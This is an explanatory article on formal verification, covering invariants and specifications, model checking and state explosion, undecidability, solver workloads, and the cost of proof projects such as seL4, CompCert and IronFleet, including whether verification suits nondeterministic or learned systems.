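# Formal verification: its cost, the expertise it needs, and whether it works only for deterministic systems

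## What formal verification does and what is claimed about its limits

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification in every case the specification covers. The system may be a program, a circuit, a communication protocol or an aircraft controller. The specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must do or must never do. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) reports that chip designers routinely use formal verification tools, and that engineers have applied them widely to find software bugs, analyse embedded systems and uncover security holes.

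People often say that formal verification costs too much, needs specialists who are hard to find, and suits only well-defined deterministic systems (those whose present state and input determine their next state). Published guidance differs on the last point. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2024) lists formal verification among six ways of checking AI systems, alongside risk assessments and bias audits, with no warning about which systems it suits. Other guidance limits it to a narrow range of systems.

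### How a proof differs from a test

A tester who runs a number-sorting function on ten thousand lists and checks every answer leaves infinitely many lists untested. According to *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods* (Sheldon and Mili, 2004), such testing shows that the program is correct with respect to a much smaller specification, which is the original one restricted to the inputs on which the program succeeded. To conclude that the function sorts every list correctly, the tester has to assume that the ten thousand were representative, which the paper calls "usually a doubtful proposition".

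A proof covers all the lists at once, and the usual device for this is an invariant, a statement that stays true at every step of the program. Suppose the function works in passes. On each pass it finds the smallest number in the part of the list it has not yet dealt with and swaps that number to the front of that part. The invariant is: after k passes, the first k numbers are in order, and none of them is larger than any number in the rest. Someone now has to prove a few separate statements, known as proof obligations:

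- The invariant holds before the first pass. It does, because with k = 0 there are no first numbers to be out of order.
- If the invariant holds after k passes, it holds after k + 1. It does, because the number that moves is at least as large as everything before it and no larger than anything after it.
- After n passes over a list of length n, the invariant covers the whole list, so the list is in order.

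Nothing in this argument depends on which numbers the list contains or how many there are.

Sheldon and Mili write the result of any check, whether a test or a proof, as P(S ≥ R | A) = p, where p is the probability that system S satisfies specification R given assumptions A. A proof brings p to 1, at least in principle, but the result still depends on A.

### The system, the environment and the specification

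Seshia and colleagues describe the typical verification process as having three inputs: a model of the system (S), a model of the environment (E) and the property to verify (Φ). The output is "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E and "no" otherwise. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates Φ. Some tools also provide a proof or certificate with a "yes".

The environment model is the stated set of assumptions about everything outside the system that can affect it. For the sorting function, it might be the single assumption that no other program overwrites the list during the sort. For larger systems, engineers usually allow the environment to do anything within certain constraints instead of trying to predict it, so the model includes more behaviours than can really occur. A proof against such a model still holds in the real world, provided that the model includes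 the real behaviours. However, the tool may raise false alarms by reporting failures that could only follow from something that never happens. Seshia and colleagues expect that for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, a model loose enough to cover the real behaviours would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

The specification needs just as much care. Gernot Heiser, an operating-systems researcher, shows why with the sorting function in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025). For an input list A and an output list R, he builds up the specification one condition at a time:

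1. R is a list of integers.
2. R has the same length n as A.
3. R is in order: each element is at least as large as the one before it.
4. Every element of R occurs in A.
5. Each integer occurs exactly as many times in R as in A.

Condition 3 is what most people mean by "sorted". But a function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1 satisfies conditions 1 to 3, and is easy to prove correct against them. Condition 4 rules that function out, and condition 5 is needed because a function that satisfies the first four could still return 0, 0, 1 when given the list 1, 0, 1.

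As the specification grows, the code stays the same but the proof gets longer. In the pass-by-pass function above, the invariant establishes condition 3. Condition 5 also requires showing that each pass only swaps two numbers and so never changes which numbers the list contains. More broadly, Heiser criticizes researchers for comparing verification projects by lines of proof per line of code, a ratio that means little unless the reader also knows how complete each specification was.

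A proof of all five conditions establishes functional correctness, the property that a program computes exactly what its specification requires. Many useful proofs establish weaker properties, such as that a program never reads outside its own memory. The five conditions don't limit running time, so a sorting function could satisfy all of them and still be too slow to use.

### Who or what does the work

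Methods of formal verification fall into three families, which differ mainly in how they divide the labour between people and machines.

In model checking, an engineer describes the system as states and steps between states, and a program explores every reachable state to check whether the property holds. With automated solvers, a programmer annotates the code with its specification and often with invariants. A tool turns these annotations into proof obligations, and a solver decides each one or stops without an answer. In interactive proof, a person or an AI system writes the argument step by step in a tool such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, and the tool checks each step.

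The families overlap, since many model checkers call solvers and most interactive tools can pass small steps to one. Their trade-offs still differ. Heiser judges solvers to be relatively cheap when they work, but very limited in the complexity of the specifications they can handle. He sees next to no chance that anyone will soon use them to verify something as intricate as seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers verified it by interactive proof. Heiser works on seL4 himself, so he has a stake in the comparison.

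In every family of methods, a proof relies on assumptions that form its trusted base. A proof about source code holds for the running program only if the compiler translated the code faithfully and the processor executes instructions as documented. The proof checker is also part of the trusted base. This is one reason to have a solver produce a certificate with a "yes" answer. A small independent program can check the certificate, so nobody has to trust the large, complicated solver. Sheldon and Mili point out that every method relies on such assumptions. Testers assume that the test conditions are at least as demanding as the conditions of use, and people who write proofs assume that the real machine matches the method's mathematical description of it.

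### The claim that formal verification suits only deterministic systems

Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan, then at the British safety consultancy Adelard, wrote *Verification of the learned model* as guidance for the University of York. They conclude that the techniques they discuss are "only applicable to well-specified deterministic or tractable systems".

The sentence closes a passage on Reluplex, a 2017 solver that checks neural networks (functions built from layers of weighted sums, whose weights come from training). "These techniques" therefore means Reluplex and similar tools, not model checking or interactive proof in general. Khlaaf and Ryan also wrote "deterministic or tractable", so a system with some randomness could still qualify if it were simple enough to analyse.

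They argue that traditional formal methods cannot be applied unchanged to learned systems. These methods assume that engineers can work out what a system does from its design and source code. But the design of a learned system determines how it learns, not what it learns. A neural network's source code is mostly matrix multiplication, so engineers cannot tell from reading it whether the network brakes for pedestrians.

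The other part concerns specifications. Reluplex works on the trained weights, but its users must supply the requirements as mathematical constraints. Khlaaf and Ryan develop this point in a longer version of the guidance, one of the technical notes collected in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020). The Reluplex team tested its solver on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had already built that system as a large lookup table, so the requirements existed before the network did. There is no such table for a car's cameras and laser scanners, and Khlaaf and Ryan hold that nobody can write down bounded requirements for them. Their argument is therefore mostly about whether a system is "well-specified", and they offer no separate argument about randomness.

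The guidance is undated, but its references show that it describes the state of the art of about 2019. The network verifiers it discusses appeared between 2010 and 2018, the software pages it cites were last accessed in March 2019, and its newest reference is the 2020 collection, issued that February.

Bloomfield and colleagues still call formal verification potentially important for some classes of learned system. They suspect that vision systems may be intrinsically unverifiable against the properties that matter for a car's safety, but think engineers could in principle formulate such properties for planning components. Companion guidance from the University of York is much more confident, and describes formal verification of a learned model as a source of "irrefutable evidence" that the model has its formally specified properties. The two views are just about compatible, because what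 verification can show depends on whether anyone can write the properties down.

The reason about design and learning is older than the guidance. Khlaaf and Ryan take it from a 2003 paper by Schumann, Gupta and Nelson on neural-network controllers. Related NASA work shows what kind of system researchers had in mind at the time. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* studies an F-15 flight controller whose network keeps training in flight so that it can compensate for damage such as a jammed control surface. They built a monitor instead of a proof. It calculates an error bar around the network's output, a band that should contain the true value with 95% probability. In their simulations the band widened sharply after damage.

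Mili, Jiang and colleagues, in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*, argued that traditional testing and proving both depend on assumptions that fail for a system that keeps adapting. Sheldon and Mili even gloss "deterministic" as "traditional", with "adaptive" as its opposite. In that usage, a deterministic program is one whose function does not change after release. This has little to do with chance, and a network that engineers train once and then freeze would count as deterministic.

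### One claim or three

The reputation described at the start combines claims that need different evidence. Traces of all of them appear in the 2020 collection, where Khlaaf and Ryan complain that the network verifiers available at the time did not scale, required manual reasoning and were often specific to one model.

Some claim that the computation formal verification requires grows too fast as systems get larger. Complexity theory and measured running times are the relevant evidence. Another claim is that too few people can write the specifications and proofs, or that writing them takes too long. Project records and studies of users are the evidence for judging this. Either difficulty can occur without the other. A model checker may run out of memory on a problem that took an afternoon to describe, while a team may spend years on an interactive proof that the proof checker then verifies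 quickly.

Unlike the claims about cost and expertise, the claim that formal verification works only for deterministic systems concerns what anyone can prove at all, whatever the budget. It is also the vaguest of the three. A draft specification on the analysis of AI systems from the standards bodies ISO/IEC includes formal methods among the means and "non-deterministic outputs" among the challenges, but that phrase could refer to several quite different situations.

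### Five things "not deterministic" can mean

Computer scientists reserve the word "nondeterministic" for systems that have several possible next states with no probabilities attached. For example, when two programs share a memory, either may write first. A proof about such a system has to cover every order of events. Seshia and colleagues describe nondeterminism as the usual way to model an environment in the field's traditional successes.

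In a probabilistic system, the next state is drawn from a stated distribution. For example, a network device that detects a collision waits for a random time, drawn from a distribution its designers chose, before it sends again. The claim that it never fails may be false, but "the message gets through within ten attempts with probability at least 0.999" is a precise statement that is either true or false of the model.

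Often events have probabilities that nobody knows. Engineers can only estimate from data, for example, how often drivers run a red light at a given junction. A proof that uses the estimate may not hold for the true frequency. Seshia and colleagues argue that the model itself should represent this uncertainty, and point to convex Markov decision processes, which combine choice with chance and let each probability range over a set of values.

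Learned behaviour is different again and need not involve chance. Once training stops, the weights of a network are a fixed list of numbers, and the same input produces the same output, apart from small rounding differences between machines. But the network does not follow a rule that a person wrote and can read. If training continues in use, as in the F-15 controller, the system keeps changing slightly after engineers have verified it. Learning and chance can also occur together. A language model computes probabilities for the next word from fixed, learned weights, and the software around it usually draws a word at random according to those probabilities.

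Finally, formal verification cannot check behaviour that nobody has specified. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects in a camera image. No formula defines which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Φ, the property to verify, would still be missing if a programmer replaced the network with hand-written, deterministic code.

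## Why checking every behaviour is expensive for a computer

No algorithm can check every behaviour of any program it is given and always give the right answer. Such an algorithm does exist for systems with finitely many states, but a system may have too many states for it to finish within a human lifetime.

### What undecidability rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Henry Gordon Rice generalized this result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem covers every property of what programs compute, except trivial properties that all programs have or that none have. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts every list correctly.

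Rice's theorem follows from Turing's result by a short argument. Suppose someone had an algorithm that could always tell whether a program sorts correctly. To find out whether some other program A halts, they could write a new program that runs A and then sorts its own input. The new program sorts correctly if A halts, and never returns anything if A runs forever. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

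Both theorems concern a single automatic method that answers correctly for all programs. It is still possible to prove that a given program is correct, as the sorting proof in the previous section did. The theorems also allow for tools that sometimes answer "unknown". Such a tool is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and its practical value depends on how often it answers "unknown". A May 2011 article in Communications of the ACM described tools that prove termination automatically. In a comment in the same magazine, one writer responded that unsolvability had seemed "an insurmountable wall" in graduate school. The tools do not solve the halting problem, but they can handle moderately large industrial programs such as Windows device drivers.

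Undecidability doesn't strictly apply to a program on a particular machine, because the machine's memory is finite and a checker could in principle go through all its possible contents. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000,000 possible contents, which is too many to check one by one.

### How hard finite systems are in theory

The basic hard problem for finite systems is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A formula with 300 variables has 2^300 possible settings, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check and that every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into SAT. Nobody has found an algorithm that solves all SAT problems in time polynomial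 in the length of the formula, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Model checkers often check properties that unfold over time, such as "whenever a process asks for the printer, it eventually gets it". Engineers can write these in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "until" and "in the next step" to ordinary logic. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner summarize the classic results in *Weak Kripke Structures and LTL*. In 1985 Sistla and Clarke proved that checking LTL properties is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE includes every problem in NP (Katoen, 2019). Lichtenstein and Pnueli then showed that the difficulty comes only from the length of the formula. For a fixed formula, the running time grows linearly with the size of the system's state graph.

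Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen describe an algorithm for checking every behaviour of a system against a property written as a logical formula. The tool negates the formula and builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the property. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. The tool then combines the automaton with the system and searches for a run that both allow. The total time grows in proportion to the size of the system and exponentially with the length of the formula.

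Kuhtz and Finkbeiner show how a long formula can make even a tiny system hard to check. Their example system is a row of forks. At each fork, a run passes through either a state where p is true or a state where p is false. Ten forks need only about 30 states but allow 1,024 routes, each corresponding to one setting of ten true-or-false variables. An LTL formula can use "in the next step" to refer to the value of p at each fork. Checking whether any route satisfies the formula is then the same as solving a SAT problem.

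They also found that the problem is PSPACE-hard only when the state graph has two different loops within a group of states that can all reach one another. Otherwise, the problem is in coNP, the class of problems where a "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check, which in this case is a counterexample.

### State explosion

Checking time grows in proportion to the number of states, and that number multiplies with every part that engineers add to a system. Ten parts with ten states each have 10^10 combinations, which a checker could cover in ten seconds at a billion states per second. Twenty such parts have 10^20 combinations and would take more than 3,000 years. Even two 32-bit variables have 2^64 combinations, or about 1.8 × 10^19, which would take about 585 years at the same speed. In *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality*, Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, calls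 this state explosion the technique's major disadvantage and says that it is impossible to avoid in the worst case.

Many real checks are also far slower than a billion states per second. *EPIC* (2026) describes a design in which network switches help computers combine their data. The researchers modelled a small tree-shaped network in which each client sends three packets and the network may lose one packet at any moment. The largest check covered 439,476,508 distinct states and took 146 minutes on a 75-core workstation, or about 50,000 new states per second. At that rate, checking every combination of the two 32-bit variables would take nearly 12 million years. A check of the same operation in another mode of the design covered 901,703 states and took 20 seconds. The larger check had about 490 times as many states and took about 440 times as long, so the time grew almost in proportion to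 the number of states.

The number of states depends heavily on how much detail engineers put in the model. *TraceFix* (2026) used TLC, the standard model checker for the specification language TLA+, to check protocols that coordinate several AI agents. The largest protocol had seven agents and 7.7 million distinct states, and every check finished in under a minute. The models describe which agent may send which message and when, but leave out what the agents compute.

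*PaxosLease Revisited* (2026) examines a protocol that gives one computer at a time temporary ownership of a resource. The model checker TLC explored more than five billion distinct states, even though it covered only small, fixed configurations. The paper proves the timing arithmetic separately in TLAPS, a proof tool for TLA+. It also deliberately weakens individual rules, for example by starting a timer too late, and the recorded violations of exclusive ownership involve only 18 to 43 states. A few dozen states can therefore be enough to demonstrate a mistake, even when ruling out all mistakes takes billions.

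### How tools avoid listing every state

Clarke adds that better data structures and search algorithms have made it possible to verify systems with "astronomical numbers of states". The main techniques all involve trade-offs.

One way to reduce the work is to describe a set of states with a formula instead of listing its members. The formula "x = y" stands for all 4.3 billion states in which two 32-bit variables are equal. A symbolic model checker starts with a formula for the initial states, extends it to cover the states the system can reach in one more step, and repeats this until no new states appear. Many checkers store the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one bit at a time and share their common parts. The time and memory needed are hard to predict, because the size of a diagram depends on the structure of the set rather than the number of states in it.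 A diagram for "x = y" needs about a hundred nodes if it tests the bits of x and y alternately, but billions if it tests all of x first. For multiplication, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of bits, whatever order it tests them in.

Bounded model checking asks a narrower question: can the system violate the property within k steps? The tool writes this as one formula, with a separate copy of the system's variables for each moment:

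I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

Here I means that s₀ is an initial state, T means that each state can follow from the one before, and the final bracket means that property P fails in at least one state. A solver looks for values that make the formula true. Any such values describe a counterexample. If there are none, the system is safe for k steps, but this result doesn't cover step k + 1.

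A bounded search of a finite system covers every reachable state if the bound is large enough. In the largest *EPIC* check, the bound needed was 115, but the researchers learned this from the exhaustive search that a bounded search is meant to avoid. According to *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026), bounded search with Apalache, a solver-based checker for TLA+, suits behaviours beyond what TLC can enumerate.

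The solver still has to solve an NP-complete problem, or a harder one if the formula includes richer kinds of arithmetic. It is usually far faster than trying every setting, because when a partial setting leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which choices caused it and adds a condition that excludes that combination from the rest of the search. No theorem guarantees that this will be fast on a given formula, and a small change to a program can turn a one-second query into one that never finishes.

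Partial-order reduction helps check processes that run side by side. If one process updates its private counter while another updates its own, both orders lead to the same state, so the checker can follow one order and skip the other. This helps little when the processes constantly access the same memory. Engineers also can't use it to check properties that refer to the exact next step, since skipping an order can change what comes next.

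Abstraction leaves out detail and restores some of it when needed. Suppose a program opens a file only if the user ticks a box, sets a flag when it opens the file, and much later reads the file only if the flag is set. An engineer wants to prove that the program never reads an unopened file. The tool might begin by tracking only whether the file is open. It then finds a run that reads the file without opening it. The tool checks this run against the real program and finds it impossible, because the flag would not be set. It therefore starts again, tracking the flag as well. There are now at most four combinations of facts at each line of the program, and none of the reachable ones leads to a bad read. As with a loose environment model, the result also holds for the real program because the abstraction includes every real run.

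This cycle of counterexamples and refinements may never end, since some programs would need infinitely many facts. More generally, automatic tools usually have to risk either false alarms or missed bugs, according to the lecture slides *Formal Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2021).

### How much computing this takes in practice

The field's annual competitions show roughly how much computing verification can take. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, evaluated 61 verifiers for C programs on a set of 36,402 verification tasks. The Model Checking Contest (MCC, 2026) used about six and a half years of processor time for some 177,000 runs, which 772 processor cores completed in under 20 days. The 2025 contest for SMT solvers took 9.98 processor-years, which a cluster with a thousand cores could complete in four days, and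 SMT-COMP (2026) cut the number of problems to keep the next contest manageable. These totals include runs in which a tool failed to find an answer, so they measure the computing used to attempt the problems, not the amount needed to solve them all.

Amazon uses solvers on a much larger scale. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty*, a retrospective from 2026, says that the production services of the company's automated reasoning group process billions of queries a day. Many of Amazon's queries concern security settings. For example, a customer may want to know whether their access rules would let in anyone they did not intend. A solver can answer this for all possible requests at once, without sending any. Northwest Quantum Nexus' *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, a repost of an Amazon article, attributes about one billion checks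 a day to cvc5, an open-source solver.

These are Amazon's own figures, and they measure the number of queries more than their difficulty. In the invited talk *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, Amazon researcher Whalen distinguishes "real-time" queries about security policies and networks from large queries about code and hardware. He places the large ones at the limits of what current solvers can feasibly handle.

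### Systems with several possible next steps

None of these methods needs a deterministic system. If two processes each add 1 to a shared counter by reading it and then writing back the new value, their four steps can occur in six orders. In two of them the counter goes up by 2, and in the other four one process overwrites the other's update. A model checker checks all six orders, whereas a tester might run the program a million times without the scheduler producing a bad one.

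Longer processes can interleave in far more orders. Two processes of ten steps each have 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 possible orders. A model checker covers all of them without a separate run for each. If each process only moves through its own ten steps, the pair is always in one of 11 × 11 = 121 states. The checker visits each state once and follows every step that could come next. With a third process, there are about 5.6 trillion orders but only 1,331 states. Shared variables increase the number of states because different orders can then leave different values in them.

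Engineers treat unpredictable surroundings in the same way. The *EPIC* model allows a packet to disappear at any moment, without giving a probability for it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, used model checking on the code that starts its data-centre machines, representing every effect that hardware could have on the code's memory. The verification runs again whenever developers change this code.

Formal verification can work for systems that are nondeterministic in the technical sense. However, Heiser explains that nondeterminism makes confidentiality harder to prove. Suppose a specification says only that a function returns true or false. A function that returns the opposite of a secret bit meets this specification but leaks the secret. The solution for the seL4 kernel was to remove nondeterminism wherever it affected confidentiality, for example by making the scheduler run processes in a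 strict rotation.

### Replacing enumeration with an invariant

All the methods so far explore states in some form. An invariant makes this unnecessary. For example, a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n might start with i = 0 and s = 0. As long as i is less than n, it increases i by 1 and then adds the new i to s. Checking the loop by running it for every 32-bit value of n would take about 9.2 × 10^18 passes, or some 290 years at a billion passes per second.

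The invariant is s = i(i + 1)/2, together with i ≤ n. It leads to three proof obligations:

- At the start, i and s are both 0, and 0 = 0 × 1/2.
- If the invariant holds before a pass, then s becomes i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. This is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. The loop makes a pass only if i < n, so i + 1 ≤ n.
- When the loop stops, i is no longer less than n. Since i ≤ n, the two are equal and s = n(n + 1)/2.

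These few lines of algebra cover every n, including numbers too large for any computer. On a real machine, s also has to fit in its variable. An unsigned 32-bit s overflows once n reaches 92,682, so the programmer must either limit n or use a larger variable for s.

A machine can easily check the algebra, but finding the invariant is harder. The invariant has to imply the wanted property, and if it holds before a pass of the loop, it must also hold after. For example, "s is never negative" is true throughout this loop, but it can't be proved from that statement alone. The statement allows a state with s = 0 and i = −10, from which the next pass would make s negative. The loop never reaches such a state, but the proof has to rule it out, and adding i ≥ 0 to the invariant is enough. Real programs may need hundreds of such additions, covering every data structure the code uses.

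Some tools look for invariants automatically. The IC3 algorithm takes a state from which the system could go wrong, tries to show that the system can't reach it, and generalizes the reason to exclude many similar states at once. Because of undecidability, no tool can find a checkable invariant for every correct program. When the tools fail, a person has to work out why the program is correct and express the reason as a formula. An invariant can reduce centuries of machine time to almost nothing, but finding one often takes expert time. According to Heiser, model checking is automatic but suffers from state explosion, while interactive proof can deal even with infinitely many states but is "very labour-intensive".

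## What completed proof projects cost and what they delivered

The best record of how much labour an interactive proof takes comes from seL4, the kernel that Heiser works on. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can damage anything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so device drivers and most other services run as ordinary programs outside it. That left 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. In July 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, finished a proof in Isabelle that the C code does what a mathematical specification of the kernel requires. According to *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, the team's own summary, the proof covers about 7,500 lines of the C. The team assumed that the start-up code, the assembly code, the compiler and the hardware were correct.

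### How much work seL4 took

People quote anything from 11 to 25 person-years for seL4 because they count different things. Klein (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, breaks the work down as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General tools and proof libraries | 9 |
| Writing the specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that a detailed design matches the abstract specification | 8 |
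| Proving that the C code matches the detailed design | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The proof therefore took about 20 person-years with the tools and about 11 without them. Heiser uses the figure of 11 in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*. Klein's earlier paper, *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, gives around 25 person-years for the whole project and about 12 for the kernel proof, in an account that includes exploratory work and models the team later dropped. On the project's mailing list, team member Toby (2015) recommended the 2014 figures as authoritative. He was replying to a question about an article that claimed verified software costs 25 times as much as unverified software. He guessed that its author had compared the 25 person-years with the single person-year that a simple teaching kernel might take.

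Sources also differ on the size of the proof. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives 200,000 lines of Isabelle and describes them as manually written. But the *seL4* summary says this total includes libraries and program-generated proofs. Heiser counts 165,000 hand-written lines.

Klein's 2014 paper puts the cost of the 22.7 person-years at $362 per line of code. Klein's earlier account gives about $700 per line for all 25 person-years, and under $350 for the 12 spent on the kernel. The $362 figure covers almost twice as much work as the $350 figure. Over 8,700 lines, $362 implies a labour cost of about $140,000 per person-year, while the earlier figures imply about $250,000. Later summaries differ on what the cost covers. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, present the $362 as the cost of the correctness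 proof alone. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on Heiser's blog, gives "less than $400" and says that this excludes the tools, although the 2014 calculation includes them.

### Is that expensive?

The team compares its costs with those of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. By an industry rule of thumb, certification at the scheme's second-highest level, EAL6, costs about $1,000 per line, about three times as much as the full seL4 proof. (The team's first paper on seL4 gave the EAL6 figure as $10,000, which Klein later corrected as a typo.) The seL4 proof also formally links the design to the code, which even the highest level, EAL7, doesn't require.

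The comparison has weaknesses. The $1,000 appears to come from an estimate that Green Hills, a company selling a competing kernel, made for its own product. Klein also concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair", because certification mostly addresses security and involves much more than verification. He argues, however, that verification is the most expensive part and that functional correctness is at least as hard to prove as a specific security property. Potts and colleagues go further, declaring that affordability is no longer a barrier. Half of them worked for General Dynamics, a defence company that planned to sell products based on seL4.

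The proof was expensive compared with ordinary software. A standard estimating tool put the cost of developing seL4 conventionally, with no special assurance, at 4 person-years, and the actual total was 5.7 times that. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, puts the difference at about a factor of five. Klein forecast that a team using the same methods on a new kernel would need 8 person-years, or twice the conventional estimate, because the tools and libraries now existed. The 2016 blog post gives a factor of two to three, based on Pistachio, an unverified microkernel that took about 6 person-years. The post notes that Pistachio's figure excludes later work to find bugs.

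### Other finished projects

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at the French research institute INRIA wrote most of it inside the proof tool Rocq, then called Coq. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* explains the main theorem, which covers source programs that never perform an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array. For these programs, the compiler either produces code that behaves as the source program prescribes or stops with an error message. Leroy's slides for a 2011 talk, *Verifying a compiler*, report 50,000 lines of Coq and 4 person-years of effort. By 2018 the project had grown to about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years, according to the Hasp Project's course slides, *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

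Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues at Microsoft Research verified two distributed systems in *IronFleet* (2015). In such systems, several computers cooperate over a network that may lose, delay or duplicate messages. One of the two keeps copies of a service synchronized, and the other spreads stored data over many machines. The team used an automated solver and spent about 3.7 person-years, including time developing the method, to produce about 5,100 lines of program code and 39,000 lines of proof.

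*HACL\** (Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) describes a verified library of cryptographic routines that Mozilla began to use in Firefox. The project's tools generated about 7,000 lines of C from about 23,000 lines of code and proof. Simple routines took around a person-week each, while those that depend on arithmetic with very large numbers took several person-months.

The three larger projects produced proof at similar rates. The rate was about 15,000 lines per person-year for seL4 without its tools, 12,500 to 17,000 for CompCert and 10,500 for IronFleet. The comparison is rough because lines are not equivalent across tools and CompCert's total includes the compiler itself.

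Records of finished projects also leave out the failures. Klein mentions two. In the late 1970s, a team at UCLA spent 5 person-years on a secure version of Unix and completed 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs about the code. Much later, the Verisoft XT team tried to prove the functional correctness of Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several operating systems on one machine. They gave up and demonstrated some of the techniques on a small, idealized substitute.

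### Why the cost grows faster than the specification

The steady rate of lines per person-year agrees with a more careful study. In *Productivity for proof engineering*, Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) extracted size and effort from the history of nine projects connected with seL4 and found that effort grew linearly with lines of proof, both for projects and for individuals.

The next question is how much proof a specification needs. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate statements that make up a large proof. The lemmas came from seL4 and from the two largest software proofs in a public archive, with about 215,000 lines of proof in all. Proof size grew with the square of the size of the statement. If S is the size of a statement, P the size of its proof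 and E the effort, the two findings together give:

P ≈ aS² and E ≈ bP, so E ≈ abS²

Doubling the size of the statement then quadruples the effort. Heiser finds this intuitive, because proving that code preserves an invariant means considering all the data the invariant mentions and all the code that can change it, and both grow with the system. In seL4, for example, the team proved about 80 invariants. Each had to hold across the entire kernel, so the team had to check every new function against the existing invariants and every new invariant against the existing functions. Establishing invariants took 80% of the effort in the first and larger of the two proofs.

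The quadratic rule is less reliable than it looks. Klein and colleagues explain that Matichuk's team measured a statement's size by counting the different definitions it uses, leaving out any that the finished proof never needed. Without that adjustment, the pattern was much weaker in most projects, and nobody can make the adjustment exactly before the proof exists. The constant a also varied widely between projects. Other researchers examined about 200 articles in the archive and found that the rule fitted only about 50 of them well, though it fitted proofs about software best. The rule also describes single lemmas, and Klein and colleagues say more work is needed to show that it applies to the specification of a whole system.

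Nondeterminism can also add to the cost. The confidentiality proofs for seL4 required a deterministic abstract specification. Making the specification deterministic took 18.5 person-months, and the proofs themselves took 20.4. Leroy restricted CompCert to deterministic languages and execution environments because this made the main theorem much easier to prove. Since the source and compiled programs each had only one possible behaviour, he could follow the source program's execution and show that the compiled program matched it.

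### Why lines of proof per line of code mislead

Heiser was responding to a peer-reviewed paper that used the ratio of proof lines to code lines to suggest that newer methods were several times more efficient than the one used for seL4. His sorting example showed that this ratio depends on how complete the specification is. He also objected that the ratio makes sense only if proof size grows in proportion to code size. If it grows quadratically, large systems look inefficient even when their teams worked just as well.

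Heiser obtained the underlying numbers, shown below in thousands of lines. CertiKOS is another verified kernel, SeKVM is a verified version of the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, and Ironclad is an earlier Microsoft project related to IronFleet. The last column shows proof size divided by the square of specification size.

| System | Method | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
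|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | solver | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Unnamed system A | solver | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Unnamed system B | solver | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

seL4 needed three times as much proof as SeKVM relative to code size, but slightly less relative to the square of the specification size. By the second measure, Ironclad and system B, which used solvers, still did better by a factor of about three. System A is an outlier, and Heiser suspects that fixed overhead dominates in such a small project. He acknowledges that six systems are too few to establish any rule, but they do show that the ranking depends on which ratio is used.

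### Splitting a system into modules

If cost does grow with the square of the specification, dividing a system into independent parts should save a great deal. Heiser works this out for a system whose specification has size S and whose verification costs V, where V = cS². Split into k equal modules, each has a specification of size S/k and costs:

c(S/k)² = V/k²

The k modules together cost k × V/k² = V/k, so five modules would cost a fifth as much as the undivided system.

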